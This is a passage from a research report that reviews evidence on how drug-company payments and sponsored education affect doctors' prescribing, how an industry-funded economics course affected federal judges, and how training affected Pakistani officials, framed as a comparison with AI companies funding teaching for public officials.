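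The dose-response pattern is weaker evidence of causation here than usual, because a company that spent most on the doctors who already prescribed its drugs most would produce the same pattern. The prescribing data also cover all of 2013, while the payment data cover only the second half, so some of the prescribing came before the payments.

Most payments are meals, so researchers can test whether very small gifts matter. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) covers 279,669 doctors and four brand-name drugs: a statin for cholesterol, two drugs for blood pressure and an antidepressant. Meals made up 95% of the payments for these drugs and cost less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal were more likely to choose the promoted drug over others in its class than doctors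 who had accepted none, with odds ratios of 1.18 for the statin, 1.52 and 1.70 for the blood pressure drugs, and 2.18 for the antidepressant. Doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at even higher rates.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, so a large ratio can go with a small change when the event is rare. The antidepressant accounted for 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, and multiplying those odds by 2.18 gives a share of about 1.3%. The statin accounted for 8.8% of its class, and a ratio of 1.18 would raise that to roughly 10.2%. The statin's share would rise by about twice as many percentage points as the antidepressant's, even though the statin has the lowest ratio of the four drugs and the antidepressant has the highest.

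*Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* (Sharma, Vadhariya et al., 2018) covers six expensive products that had cheap and similarly effective substitutes. One of them, Vimovo, combines a painkiller with a drug that protects the stomach. Sixty tablets had a list price of $2,259, while the two ingredients cost about $231 when bought separately. Among 667,278 doctors, for four of the six products, those who had taken money from the maker had higher odds of prescribing the product, with odds ratios between 2.2 and 8.1. The highest ratio was for a drug that only 116 of the doctors prescribed. The association was much weaker after the researchers adjusted for each doctor's specialty and how much the doctor prescribed in that class of drugs.

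Reviews of the older research had less evidence to draw on. A 2010 review by Spurling and colleagues reached no definite conclusion about whether information from drug companies changed the frequency, cost or quality of prescribing. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 19 studies. Fifteen consistently linked company contact to more prescribing of the promoted drug, worse prescribing or higher costs, and in the other four the results varied with the drug and the kind of contact. Pooling six studies gave an odds ratio of 2.52 (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 3.50) for the link between company contact and prescribing.

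Brax and colleagues rated this evidence as moderate in quality. Thirteen of the studies were cross-sectional, so they compared doctors at one point in time, and half had about 200 participants or fewer. None measured what happened to patients. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* (Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach, 2017) reached a similar conclusion from 49 studies, but those studies were too different to pool, and many only asked doctors what they thought of sales representatives.

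Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, reviewed ten US studies of opioids and other painkillers, with 44 comparisons in total. In 38, doctors with company payments or contact prescribed more, or their prescriptions cost more. The other six examined restrictions on marketing, under which prescribing fell. All 44 are consistent with the idea that promotion raises prescribing, but this count doesn't show how large the effects were. Two of the studies could be pooled to estimate spending, which was $4,785 higher per paid doctor per year, but their results differed so much that the average is a poor guide to either. The reviewers rated their certainty as moderate for the amount prescribed and the money spent, and low for the strength of doses. They named unmeasured differences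 between paid and unpaid doctors as a key concern.

### Companies choose whom they pay

That concern applies to nearly all the evidence above. Drug companies monitor what doctors prescribe and send their representatives to the ones who prescribe a lot. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that doctors who later received a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9% more of it, by value, before they were paid. If prescribing attracts payments, paid doctors will prescribe more than unpaid ones even when the payments have no effect.

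Some researchers have played down the possibility that companies seek out doctors whose prescriptions already cost more. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* reports an average prescription cost of $114 for prescribers who took gifts worth less than $500 in a year, against $85 for those who took none. The paper concedes this possibility but argues that gifts would still help to maintain habits that suit the industry. This does not follow, because if companies only reward doctors for what they were going to do anyway, stopping the gifts would not change their prescribing.

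Researchers usually answer the objection with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in prescribing among paid doctors with the change among unpaid doctors over the same period. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration and show the average number of patients per doctor who take a promoted drug each month.

| Illustrative figures | Before the payment | After the payment | Change |
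|---|---|---|---|
| Paid doctors | 20 | 23 | +3 |
| Unpaid doctors | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Gap | 10 | 12 | +2 |

The estimated effect of the payment is two extra patients, which is the paid doctors' increase of three minus the unpaid doctors' increase of one. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that happened to everybody, perhaps a new guideline or a television advertisement. Comparing only the "after" column would give an effect of 12, but ten of those patients were there beforehand, because the company had picked doctors who already liked the drug or had many patients who needed it.

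The method removes any fixed difference between the groups and any change that affects both equally, but it cannot remove a difference in their existing trends. Suppose the paid doctors had also gained three patients in the period before the payment, and the unpaid ones had gained one. The company would then have picked doctors whose use of the drug was already growing faster, and the payment would explain none of the extra two. Researchers therefore check whether the groups followed parallel trends before the payment. Even if they did, something else may have happened to the paid doctors at the same time as the payment, such as the opening of a new clinic that brought in both patients and sales representatives.

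The estimated effect also depends on whether growth is measured in patients or in percentages. In the example, unpaid doctors' patient numbers grew by 10%. If paid doctors' numbers would also have grown by 10%, they would have reached 22 patients without the payment, which cuts its estimated effect from two patients to one. A researcher has to decide which measure of growth is more natural, and the choice can matter a good deal when effects are small.

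Much of the raw gap in insulin prescribing between paid and unpaid doctors disappears once their earlier prescribing is taken into account. In *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, Inoue, Tsugawa and colleagues (2021) matched 51,295 doctors who had received payments for long-acting insulin in 2016 with the same number who had not, by sex, experience, specialty and medical school. In 2017 the paid doctors averaged 134.5 insulin claims and the unpaid 76.8, a gap of about 58. When the researchers compared how much each group had changed since 2016, the gap was 2.4 claims. The smaller figure may be too low, because payments in 2016 and earlier had probably already affected the 2016 baseline. Even so, most of the 58-claim gap can't safely be attributed to the 2016 payments.

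### Following the same doctors over time

Carey, Lieber and Miller ran the broadest test of this kind. They used the prescriptions of a random fifth of Part D patients from 2013 to 2015 and all 574 drugs for which companies had paid at least one doctor. Their main analysis covered about 490,000 prescribers. For each doctor and drug, they compared monthly prescribing with that doctor's own past prescribing, which removes the effect of companies choosing to pay heavy prescribers. They also left out doctor-drug pairs whose first recorded payment came before August 2014, so that every paid doctor had a year of earlier prescribing for comparison.

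In the 12 months before a first payment, prescribing followed parallel trends among doctors who were about to be paid and those who were not. The paid doctors' prescribing began to rise in the month of the payment. Over the next year, they had 1.8% more patients on the promoted drug, and their patients' spending on it was 7.6% higher. The growth was concentrated in expensive drugs. The effect on patient numbers had faded after about nine months. Payments of $20 or less produced almost the same rise as payments of all sizes.

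These effects are small for any one doctor but profitable for the company. In a rough calculation that they call speculative, Carey, Lieber and Miller put the cost of a year of visits and meals for one doctor at about $600 and the resulting sales at about $3,050. Their estimates cover the first payment and any that follow within the year, nearly two on average. They also cannot separate the effect of the meal from that of the sales talk, since nearly all the payments are food brought on a visit.

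*Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume* (Zezza and Bachhuber, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare doctors who first received opioid-related payments in 2014 or 2015 with matched doctors who were never paid. The matched doctors worked in the same state and specialty, and their patients had spent similar amounts on opioids at the start. The paid doctors went on to prescribe more opioids, and more expensive ones.

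*Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks* (Agha and Zeltzer, 2019) studied doctors whom drug companies had not chosen to pay. It looked at three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, for which companies paid doctors $103 million between 2014 and 2016. About a third of family doctors and heart specialists received food, typically worth under $40. Fewer than 1% received speaking or consulting fees, but these fees made up two-thirds of the money, and companies tended to give them to specialists with many professional contacts.

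Agha and Zeltzer counted two doctors as peers if they had treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients in a year. They found that when a doctor received a fee, a peer's prescribing of the promoted drug rose by about 2%, and by more if the two shared many patients. In their sample, each fee added about 0.37 patients a quarter to the paid doctor's prescribing and 0.02 to each peer's. Since a paid doctor had about 62 peers, the peers together added more than three times as many patients as the paid doctor.

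A good deal of that effect could come from family doctors renewing what a specialist had started, rather than from persuasion, because patients who had taken no blood thinner in the previous year accounted for only 8 to 10% of the increase. The estimates of direct effects are also less certain than those in the study by Carey, Lieber and Miller, because paid doctors were already increasing their use of the drugs before the first payment. Agha and Zeltzer projected that earlier trend forward and measured how far prescribing rose above it. They estimated that each quarter with a food payment raised a doctor's prescribing by 5%, and each quarter with a fee raised it by 6%. There were too few travel payments to estimate their effect.

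Effects of this size add up as they recur over three years and spread among colleagues. Agha and Zeltzer estimated that payments raised prescriptions of the new blood thinners by 23%, and that about a quarter of the increase came through peers.

*No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used a natural experiment to estimate how payments affect doctors' prescriptions of a class of heart drugs. Many teaching hospitals have adopted conflict-of-interest policies that limit contact with sales representatives, and these policies also affected how much promotion other doctors received. Some doctors therefore got fewer payments for reasons that had little to do with how much they liked a drug. The method depends on the policies affecting other doctors' prescribing only through promotion, but a strict teaching hospital might also influence its neighbours by example.

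They found that the effect varied widely from doctor to doctor and that companies aimed their payments at the doctors who responded most. This complicates the targeting objection, because companies look for persuadable doctors as well as heavy prescribers. Their payments may therefore have more effect than the same payments would have on doctors picked at random.

### Whether patients are worse off

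More prescribing can help patients. A representative may tell a busy doctor about a good new drug, and some patients may get a treatment they should already have had. Whether payments harm patients depends on which extra prescriptions they lead to.

Cancer care offers a test because guidelines are fairly clear about when some drugs are pointless. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues, 2023) used Medicare records from 2014 to 2019 to find patients at risk of getting one of four such treatments. Guidelines advise against two of them: denosumab, a bone-strengthening drug, for prostate cancer that still responds to hormone treatment, and white-cell boosters for patients whose chemotherapy carries little risk of the fever they prevent. The other two cost more than an alternative and work no better. The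 researchers checked whether each patient's cancer doctor had received money from the drug's maker in the previous year. The median amount ranged from $60 to $156, depending on the drug.

| Treatment | Patients at risk | Treated, doctor paid | Treated, doctor not paid | Gap after comparing each doctor with himself or herself over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab for hormone-responsive prostate cancer | 9,799 | 49.5% | 31.4% | 7.4 points |
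| White-cell boosters with low-risk chemotherapy | 271,485 | 32.1% | 26.6% | 0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Nab-paclitaxel in place of cheaper paclitaxel | 86,394 | 15.1% | 7.3% | 1.7 points |
| Brand-name drug where a cheaper copy exists | 13,386 | 83.5% | 88.3% | 1.2 points (could be chance) |

The last column compares patients a doctor treated after a recent payment with patients the same doctor treated without one. This removes the effect of the doctor's lasting habits, including any tendency both to prescribe low-value drugs and to accept free lunches. The gap for denosumab falls from 18 points to about 7, and the gap for white-cell boosters nearly disappears. The raw differences were therefore largely differences between doctors, but a gap remains for two of the four drugs.

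The remaining difference for denosumab matters because it means that more patients got a drug that guidelines advise against. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 12.2 points. Most cancer doctors in that group had only one such patient, so the researchers could not see whether their prescribing changed over time. The comparison may also understate the effect if a payment keeps influencing a doctor after the year in which it is counted. Mitchell and colleagues measured which drugs patients received but did not follow what happened to them afterwards.

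The main danger of blood thinners is bleeding, and doctors can score each patient's risk. If sales visits taught doctors to use the drugs well, we would expect fewer high-risk patients to get them. Agha and Zeltzer found that food payments raised prescribing by about 1.7% for both high-risk and low-risk patients, with no sign that payments brought doctors closer to the guidelines. This counts against the defence that the payments simply fund education, though it doesn't establish that patients were worse off overall. Only about half of the people who should take a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat get one, so some of the new patients probably benefited.

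*Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) examines cancer drugs that doctors give to Medicare patients in the clinic. After a payment, a doctor's use of the company's drug rose by 4% over the next 12 months. The increase began in the month of the payment and disappeared within a year. Payments also led doctors to start treating patients who were already less likely to die. Carey told WUSF (2024) that payments did not seem to move doctors towards drugs that offered better survival than what patients would otherwise have received. Medicare spent more, but the study found neither longer survival nor more deaths, so it is better evidence of waste than of harm to patients.

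Other findings favour the companies. Carey, Lieber and Miller looked at five big drugs whose patents expired during their study, including the antipsychotic Abilify and the painkiller Celebrex. Doctors who had taken money for the brand moved patients to the generic version just as quickly as other doctors. For three classes of drug (statins, one type of blood pressure drug and newer antipsychotics), the researchers also scored each drug by its results in clinical trials, such as how far a statin lowers cholesterol. Payments did not change the average score of the drugs doctors prescribed, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a tiny decline.

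The test with generics is less reassuring than it looks, because companies had largely stopped paying doctors by the time the generics arrived. For one of the five drugs, the dementia treatment Namenda, they had done so about a year earlier. If the effect of a payment fades within a year, there may have been little influence left to detect. Many states also let pharmacists substitute a generic themselves. An earlier paper by Engelberg, Parsons and Tefft, which Carey, Lieber and Miller cite, had found that payments did shift doctors from generics to brands. The clinical scores rate only the drug, so they would not detect a good drug given to somebody who did not need it, which is the problem that Mitchell and colleagues looked for.

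Economists make a stronger case for the payments. When a few companies hold patents on similar drugs, they can charge high prices, and fewer patients take the drugs than would benefit from them. Anything that increases prescribing then corrects part of the shortfall. *No Free Lunch?* models the market for the heart drugs this way and concludes that payments moved prescribing closer to the best level. That conclusion rests on a model of one drug class and holds only if the drug helps the extra patients. In the cancer study, patients received denosumab when guidelines advised against it, so there was no shortfall to correct.

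Payments may also do more good when a drug is new. Carey, Lieber and Miller summarise a 2005 study by Narayanan and colleagues, which found that marketing to doctors mainly informed them during a drug's first six to 14 months on the market and mainly persuaded them after that. Agha and Zeltzer found a similar split between two kinds of payment. Lunches raised prescribing of both the promoted blood thinner and its new competitors, as one would expect if doctors had learned about the whole class. Doctors who received speaking and consulting fees prescribed less of the competitors, which looks more like loyalty.

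### What is settled and what is not

Researchers no longer seriously dispute that industry payments raise doctors' prescribing. Even Grennan and colleagues, who make the best case for payments, find this increase, and their argument that payments are beneficial depends on it. Some US states have banned or limited larger gifts, but Carey, Lieber and Miller found that payments under $20 make up most of the entries in Open Payments and raise prescribing nearly as much as larger ones. None of these studies can show whether a meal itself influences doctors or only the conversation that comes with it.

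The size of the effect is much less certain. Carey, Lieber and Miller put the rise in patients at about 2% over a year. Shapiro's study of the antipsychotic Seroquel implies about 14% in the year after a sales visit, and a 2018 version of the paper by Grennan and colleagues reported 73% for statins. These estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Agha and Zeltzer suggest that the 73% reflects a doctor's whole relationship with a company, while their own 5% is the effect of one more quarter with a payment. Estimates also depend on the method, even for the same drugs. An early version of Agha and Zeltzer's paper put the effect of small payments at about 10% and of large ones at 65%. The revised figures are 5% and 6%, although the two versions may not measure the same thing.

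It is still unclear whether payments do more harm than good. The best-documented harm is higher spending, and there is good evidence that payments led doctors to give some patients drugs they should not have had. Answering this would require a study of many kinds of drug that compares the health of patients who got a drug because of a payment with what their health would have been without the drug. Carey, Daly and Li come closest, but their study covers only cancer drugs.

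## What sponsored education does to judgment

AI companies mostly fund teaching for public officials. The studies of payments to doctors could not separate the effect of teaching from the effect of the meal that came with it. Teaching is also harder to judge than a meal because it is supposed to change decisions, and doctors who prescribe differently after a good course may do so because they learned something.

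Teaching can change people's decisions in three ways. It can give them accurate facts they lacked. It can give them selective information, which may all be true but is chosen to suit the sponsor. Or it can give them a new way of framing a question, such as the habit of asking what a rule costs before asking whom it protects. Each should affect decisions differently. New facts should help whichever option the evidence supports, whoever paid for the course. Selective information should help the sponsor's product even against rivals that are just as good. A new framing may affect decisions on subjects the course hardly covered.

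### Symposia and courses paid for by drug companies

*The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992) examined drug use at a large hospital whose doctors had taken free trips to symposia at resorts in the American sunbelt. Ten doctors attended a symposium on a new intravenous antibiotic and ten attended one on an intravenous heart drug, and the company also paid for a partner to come. The study used hospital pharmacy records to track both drugs for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it. Average use of the antibiotic rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the heart drug rose from 34 to 87. Use at other large American hospitals over the same period followed a significantly different pattern.

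These are big changes, but the study is weak evidence about teaching. The records cover the whole hospital, so they don't show whether the twenty travellers wrote the extra prescriptions. Brax and colleagues noted that the researchers ignored other marketing, such as advertisements and sales visits, and that the hospital had started stocking the heart drug only about 20 months before its symposium. The "before" average therefore probably includes the slow start of a new drug, whose use would have grown without any trip. According to Santa Clara University's *Prescribing Under the Influence*, the doctors spent several hours a day in seminars and the rest of the time enjoying the resort. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the lectures from the effect of the holiday.

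Bowman and Pearle (1988), in *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding*, came closer to isolating the sponsor's influence. They surveyed 374 doctors who attended three courses at Georgetown University, each funded mostly by a different drug company. The doctors reported their recent prescribing just before the course and six months later. Two courses covered calcium channel blockers, a class of blood pressure drug, and the third covered beta blockers. Bowman and Pearle considered the drugs within each class broadly similar in benefits, side effects and cost.

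Carlat Psychiatry Blog's *Using CME to Build Market Share* (2008) gives the figures for each course. After the course funded by the maker of Procardia, Procardia's share of new prescriptions in its class rose from 47.9% to 53.5%. After the one funded by the maker of Cardizem, a rival drug, Cardizem's share rose from 31.4% to 50.1% and Procardia's fell to 29.3%. Both courses covered the same subject and the drugs were about equally good, yet the sponsor's drug gained most each time, which new information alone wouldn't explain. After the beta blocker course, the sponsor's drug also gained more than its competitors.

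The data behind these figures are poor. Doctors estimated their own prescribing, and the study had no comparison group. In two of the courses, the researchers could not match doctors' second answers to their first, and in one of those only 43% replied the second time. The Cardizem course shows the largest shift and has the best data, with matched answers from 121 doctors. Even so, Brax and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias on four of their five criteria.

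The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* objects more generally that doctors who attend company events may already want to change what they prescribe. That could explain the Georgetown results if doctors curious about Cardizem chose the course its maker funded. Cato also objects that researchers have mostly studied promotion in situations where it could only do harm. This objection fits the Georgetown study well because the drugs were all about equally good, so no course could improve prescribing much by moving doctors from one to another. The study therefore can't show what happens when a sponsor has a better product to teach about.

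Bowman and Pearle offered five explanations for the sponsors' gains, only the first of which is about the teaching. Speakers may have favoured the sponsor's drug. Sales representatives may have talked to the doctors at the course or visited them afterwards. The course may have been part of a larger advertising campaign, or the doctors may have liked the course and thought well of the company that helped pay for it.

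### Whether the teaching itself was slanted

Some direct evidence on the speakers comes from *The Impact of Drug Company Funding*, which compares the content of two courses on calcium channel blockers with different sponsors, apparently the two that Bowman and Pearle surveyed. Although the university had guidelines meant to prevent bias, the sponsor's drug received 60% of all drug mentions in one course. In the other it received 31%, close to an even share for a drug class with three main drugs. But in both courses the speakers were more likely to report good effects for the sponsor's drug than for its rivals. Speakers can favor a drug by selecting information in this way without saying anything false.

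Wazana's *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* (2000) reviewed 29 studies of doctors' dealings with drug companies and also found that company-sponsored courses gave the sponsor's drugs more prominence than other courses did. A lecture by a company employee can affect prescribing even without a trip or a hotel. Fickweiler and colleagues describe a study by Spingarn and others at a university hospital, in which doctors who had heard such a lecture were more likely than those who had missed it to prescribe the company's drug inappropriately. The study had only 75 doctors, not randomly assigned to the lecture, but it comes closer than the resort study to measuring the effect of teaching without hospitality.

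Other studies are consistent with an effect but can't establish one. Chren and Landefeld, whose 1994 study Brax and colleagues included, compared doctors who had asked a Cleveland hospital to stock a new drug with doctors there who had not. The odds of requesting a company's drug were 7.9 times as high among doctors who had accepted that company's money to attend symposia. But with only 105 doctors, the confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 55.6, so the true difference could be tiny or very large. In Germany, Lieb and Scheurich found that doctors who avoided sponsored courses prescribed more generics and cheaper drugs. But only about one in nine of the doctors they approached took part, and doctors who refuse sponsored courses are probably already wary of drug companies.

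The best-known review on the other side, published in 2008, was commissioned by the body that accredits American medical courses. Its authors, Cervero and He, found "no evidence to support or refute" the claim that sponsored courses are biased. They objected that the Georgetown courses predated the accreditor's then-current rules, and that the increase in the number of doctors prescribing the sponsor's beta blocker was not statistically significant. The psychiatrist who writes the Carlat Psychiatry Blog replied that most of the other differences were significant and that the rules already forbade bias in 1988.

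The Georgetown and resort studies describe courses from the 1980s, so they don't show how biased accredited courses are today. But Cervero and He did have some evidence, though weak, that prescriptions for sponsors' drugs rose after sponsors' courses.

The closest medical counterpart to a year in a congressional office would be a clinical fellowship paid for by a drug company. Brax and colleagues excluded doctors in training from their review, so it does not cover such fellowships. They compared gifts, sales visits and sponsored courses and found no difference in how strongly each was linked to prescribing, but the comparison rested on six studies, too few to show whether courses are as influential as gifts.

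### An economics course for federal judges

The closest measured case of privately funded training for officials is a two-week economics course for American federal judges. Henry Manne, a founder of the law and economics movement, which applies economic analysis to legal rules, started the course in 1976, and it ran once or twice a year until 1998. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. Manne recalled that he wrote to eleven major corporations asking for $10,000 each, with a pitch he "related heavily to antitrust", the law on monopolies, and that all eleven paid. The organisers covered every expense at a beachside hotel, and judges could bring their families.

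Manne invited all federal judges and admitted them in the order they applied, partly so that nobody could accuse him of picking judges for particular donors. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended. Appointees of both parties went, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who praised the course for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

The list of lecturers also looked balanced, with both the free-market economist Milton Friedman and the liberal Paul Samuelson, but George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne gave liberal economists unfamiliar or harmless topics. According to a former director, Samuelson usually lectured on personal investment, and the labour economist Orley Ashenfelter explained how to predict the price of wine.

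In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026), Ash, Chen and Naidu matched the attendance lists to about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences. Judges who never attended already ruled differently from attendees and were changing at a different rate, so the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare each attendee only with colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.

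The method works only if the year a judge attended was unrelated to changes in that judge's views. The timing was probably partly accidental, because from 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and judges who applied late had to wait for another session. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend at some point, but party did not predict when a judge went. Older judges did tend to go earlier. Courts also assign cases roughly at random, so a judge back from the course and a colleague still waiting to go would have heard similar cases.

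| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations, and about 0.5 in the early years | Fades over time; disappears if judges who never attended are the comparison |
| Votes against federal labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Votes were already shifting before the course in the main analysis |
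| Conservative votes in labour and regulation cases | Up 5 to 30 points, depending on the method | Only about 5% of cases had been classified |
| Antitrust rulings | No clear change | About 100 cases |
| Prison sentences after conviction | Up about 6 points | Clear for two years, then uncertain |
| Length of criminal sentences | Up about 20% | Sensitive to the method |

The result on agencies matters most for rule-making, because these cases decide whether a regulator may carry out its decisions. It is also the result most open to doubt. Attendees' votes had begun to shift in the three years before the course, which might mean that judges who were already growing sceptical of regulators signed up for it. That earlier shift disappears when Ash and colleagues allow for each judge's own trend or for how many of the judge's colleagues had attended, while the increase in votes against agencies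 after the course remains. But that increase disappears when they give equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year. They also concede that they can't rule out judges timing their attendance to suit a change of mind.

Ash and colleagues give Judge E. Grady Jolly as an example. Jolly wrote that the course had given him "a sound theoretical and rational structure" for his decisions. In a 1993 case he called the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to provide an alternative water supply after groundwater contamination "arbitrary and capricious" and rejected it. Other courts have cited the ruling more than 200 times. Jolly might have ruled the same way without the course, so the example mainly shows how widely one trained judge's opinion can be cited.

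### What the judges learned

The sentencing results are the best evidence that the course changed how judges framed questions. Judges sent more people to prison after attending, although criminal law was not a main subject of the course and the donors had no obvious interest in it. The likely explanation is deterrence, the economic idea that a punishment should outweigh the expected gains from a crime. Judges who had learned to think about incentives in markets apparently applied the same thinking to defendants. The increase was smaller in drug cases and could have been chance, which fits with the fact that Friedman always began his lectures by arguing for the legalisation of recreational drugs.

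The judges' language supports the same conclusion. After the course, their opinions drew more on economic concepts, but their use of statistical and quantitative terms did not increase and may have fallen. If the course had worked mainly by teaching judges to handle evidence, as Ginsburg's compliment suggests, those terms would probably have become more common.

Framing is much harder to separate from selective information in the votes on agencies. Early law and economics scholars wrote extensively about the costs of labour and environmental regulation, so judges may have heard more about the costs of rules than about the harms they prevent. Relationships may also have played a part, as the organisers kept mailing material to the judges and inviting them to further events. Republican-appointed attendees were more likely than others to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network.

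Whether the donors got what they wanted is unclear. Manne had raised money from companies by talking about antitrust, but the data show no clear change there, though with about 100 cases only a very large change would be visible. Business tended to dislike the agencies that lost more often. The donors gained nothing from longer prison sentences. A sponsor who pays to teach a general way of thinking can't control the conclusions people draw from it, but may still gain on average if it tends to favor the sponsor's interests.

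The course may have made some judges better at their work. Ash and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Baye and Wright, which found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with this kind of training. The syllabus stayed within mainstream economics. But other judges did not cite attendees' opinions more often after the course, and citations are one rough measure of quality. Whether the shift against the agencies was an improvement depends on one's view of the agencies, and Ash and colleagues don't try to settle that.

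Manne said the course had only a diffuse influence and no direct effect on judges' decisions, according to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*. The estimates are hard to reconcile with his claim, though some have changed as the research developed. Ash, Chen and Naidu's 2017 draft reported that judges picked up economic language from colleagues who had attended, but the later version finds little evidence that the effect spread this way.

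To estimate the course's overall effect, Ash and colleagues used their most cautious estimate for labour and regulation cases, a rise of 5 percentage points in conservative votes. Because 40% of judges attended, this implies a rise of 2 points across the appeals courts. Conservative voting rose by about 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could account for about a tenth of the rise, which is a lot for a two-week course.

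Manne's donors, like the AI companies behind the AAAS fellowships, did not choose who took part. If Ash and colleagues are right, rulings changed anyway, because the donors' choice of whom to fund also determined which school of thought they supported.

### Deputy ministers and a book on cause and effect

A trial in Pakistan shows how training can affect officials' choices when no company has a stake in the result. For *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2021), Mehmood, Naseer and Chen worked with the academy that trains the trial's subjects, Pakistan's "deputy ministers". Despite their title, these are career officials, recruited through an exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year.

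The officials chose between a self-help book and *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to the methods economists use to tell cause from correlation. A lottery then decided which book each person got, with better odds for the one they preferred. People who want to learn about evidence probably differ from people who don't, so the lottery let the researchers compare officials who had wanted the same book but received different ones.

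Everybody had to write two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the assigned book and one applying it to their job. Later they watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it online. The officials had reasons to do the work properly, because the workshop counted for 5% of their graduation requirements and the best essays won shopping vouchers.

Six months after receiving the books, the officials took part in an exercise based on a real choice their government faced, between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs. The researchers recommended the labs before the officials chose, so that anyone who merely wanted to please them would pick the labs. The officials then read a summary of a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. In the trial, dewormed children earned 13% more per hour as adults, up to 20 years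 later. Both groups had initially expected a gain of about 5%.

Officials who had studied the econometrics book moved their estimates towards 13%, and the proportion choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came from those who had previously underestimated the benefit. Officials who had read the self-help book saw the same summary and mostly did not change their minds. Of these studies, this one most clearly separates the effect of receiving new information from the effect of learning a new way to weigh evidence.

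Trained officials also offered about four times as much public money for a randomised trial as the comparison group did, and less for data that showed only a correlation. The training did not change how much they would pay for a senior bureaucrat's advice. On the academy's regular tests, which the researchers did not set, they scored 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy.

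The course still affected officials' work a year later. In slides also titled *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) reported that trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by randomised trials, and recommended three times as much money for them. The officials' recommendations on other policies did not change.

The trial covered only 190 officials from one year's intake, all at the start of their careers and training from home during the pandemic. An official with 20 years in a ministry might be harder to influence. The researchers are economists who favour the methods they taught, and they measured success partly by whether officials came to trust those methods. They had no product to sell, but the officials adopted their view of what counts as good evidence. A company that can afford to run trials would benefit from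 officials who trust trials above all other evidence, even if its course never mentioned its products.

The same researchers found that a different lesson changed officials in a different way. *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports that teaching junior deputy ministers in Pakistan about the usefulness of empathy raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. The econometrics course had no measurable effect on whether officials volunteered in poor schools or visited orphanages.

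Information sometimes changes officials' decisions without any change of framing. Both Ash et al. and Mehmood et al. cite an experiment in Brazil by Hjort et al., in which mayors who learned the results of research on a policy changed their beliefs and their policies. The researchers did not train the mayors in econometrics. Perhaps the Brazilian findings were easier to act on, or the untrained Pakistani officials distrusted a trial about children's earnings 20 years later. When an AI vendor teaches officials, a critic can check the slides for errors and omissions, which is enough if officials respond to facts alone. But if they respond to the way the course teaches them to weigh facts, the course could change the rules they write even if the slides are accurate and complete.

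## Why people who are paid believe they are unaffected

Fickweiler and colleagues note that the doctors who went on the resort trips insisted the trips had not changed their prescribing, although their hospital's use of the sponsored drugs had risen sharply. Some of these doctors may have been right, but people who accept industry money commonly say the same, and most probably mean it. Sah (2023), in *How Should the US Federal Government Oversee Clinicians' Relationships With Industry?*, argues that few doctors with conflicts of interest knowingly put money ahead of patients. Most assume they can notice and resist unwanted influence.

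An official who takes company funding may feel indebted to the company, read the evidence in a slanted way, rely on whoever is easiest to ask, or hope for a job. A safeguard against one of these influences may do nothing about the others.

### Reciprocity

People who receive a gift tend to want to give something back. This effect is hard to isolate in medicine because a sales representative's lunch also comes with information and the prospect of more lunches. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) removed both influences in a laboratory experiment with students in Munich.

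One student, the decision maker, chose between two products for another student, the client. The products were lotteries with two equally likely payouts. For example, one might pay the client 5 or 11 tokens and the other 3 or 17. The decision maker earned a fixed 20 tokens a round for choosing in the client's interest. Two more students played the producers, and the one whose product was chosen got 16 tokens while the other got nothing.

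In each round the experimenters gave one producer an extra token to keep or pass to the decision maker, who would then receive two tokens. Producers had to decide before they saw the products, so a gift couldn't signal quality. They never learned which product the decision maker picked, and everyone changed partners anonymously after each round, so producers had no reason to expect a favour in return.

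| Giver's product compared with the rival, on average | Chosen when gifts were impossible | Chosen after a gift | Chosen when the producer kept the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens better | 91.7% | 92.8% | 55.6% |
| Equal | 41.7% | 85.3% | 26.2% |
| Two tokens worse | Under 10% | 47.1% | Almost never |
| Six tokens worse | Under 10% | 48.6% | Almost never |
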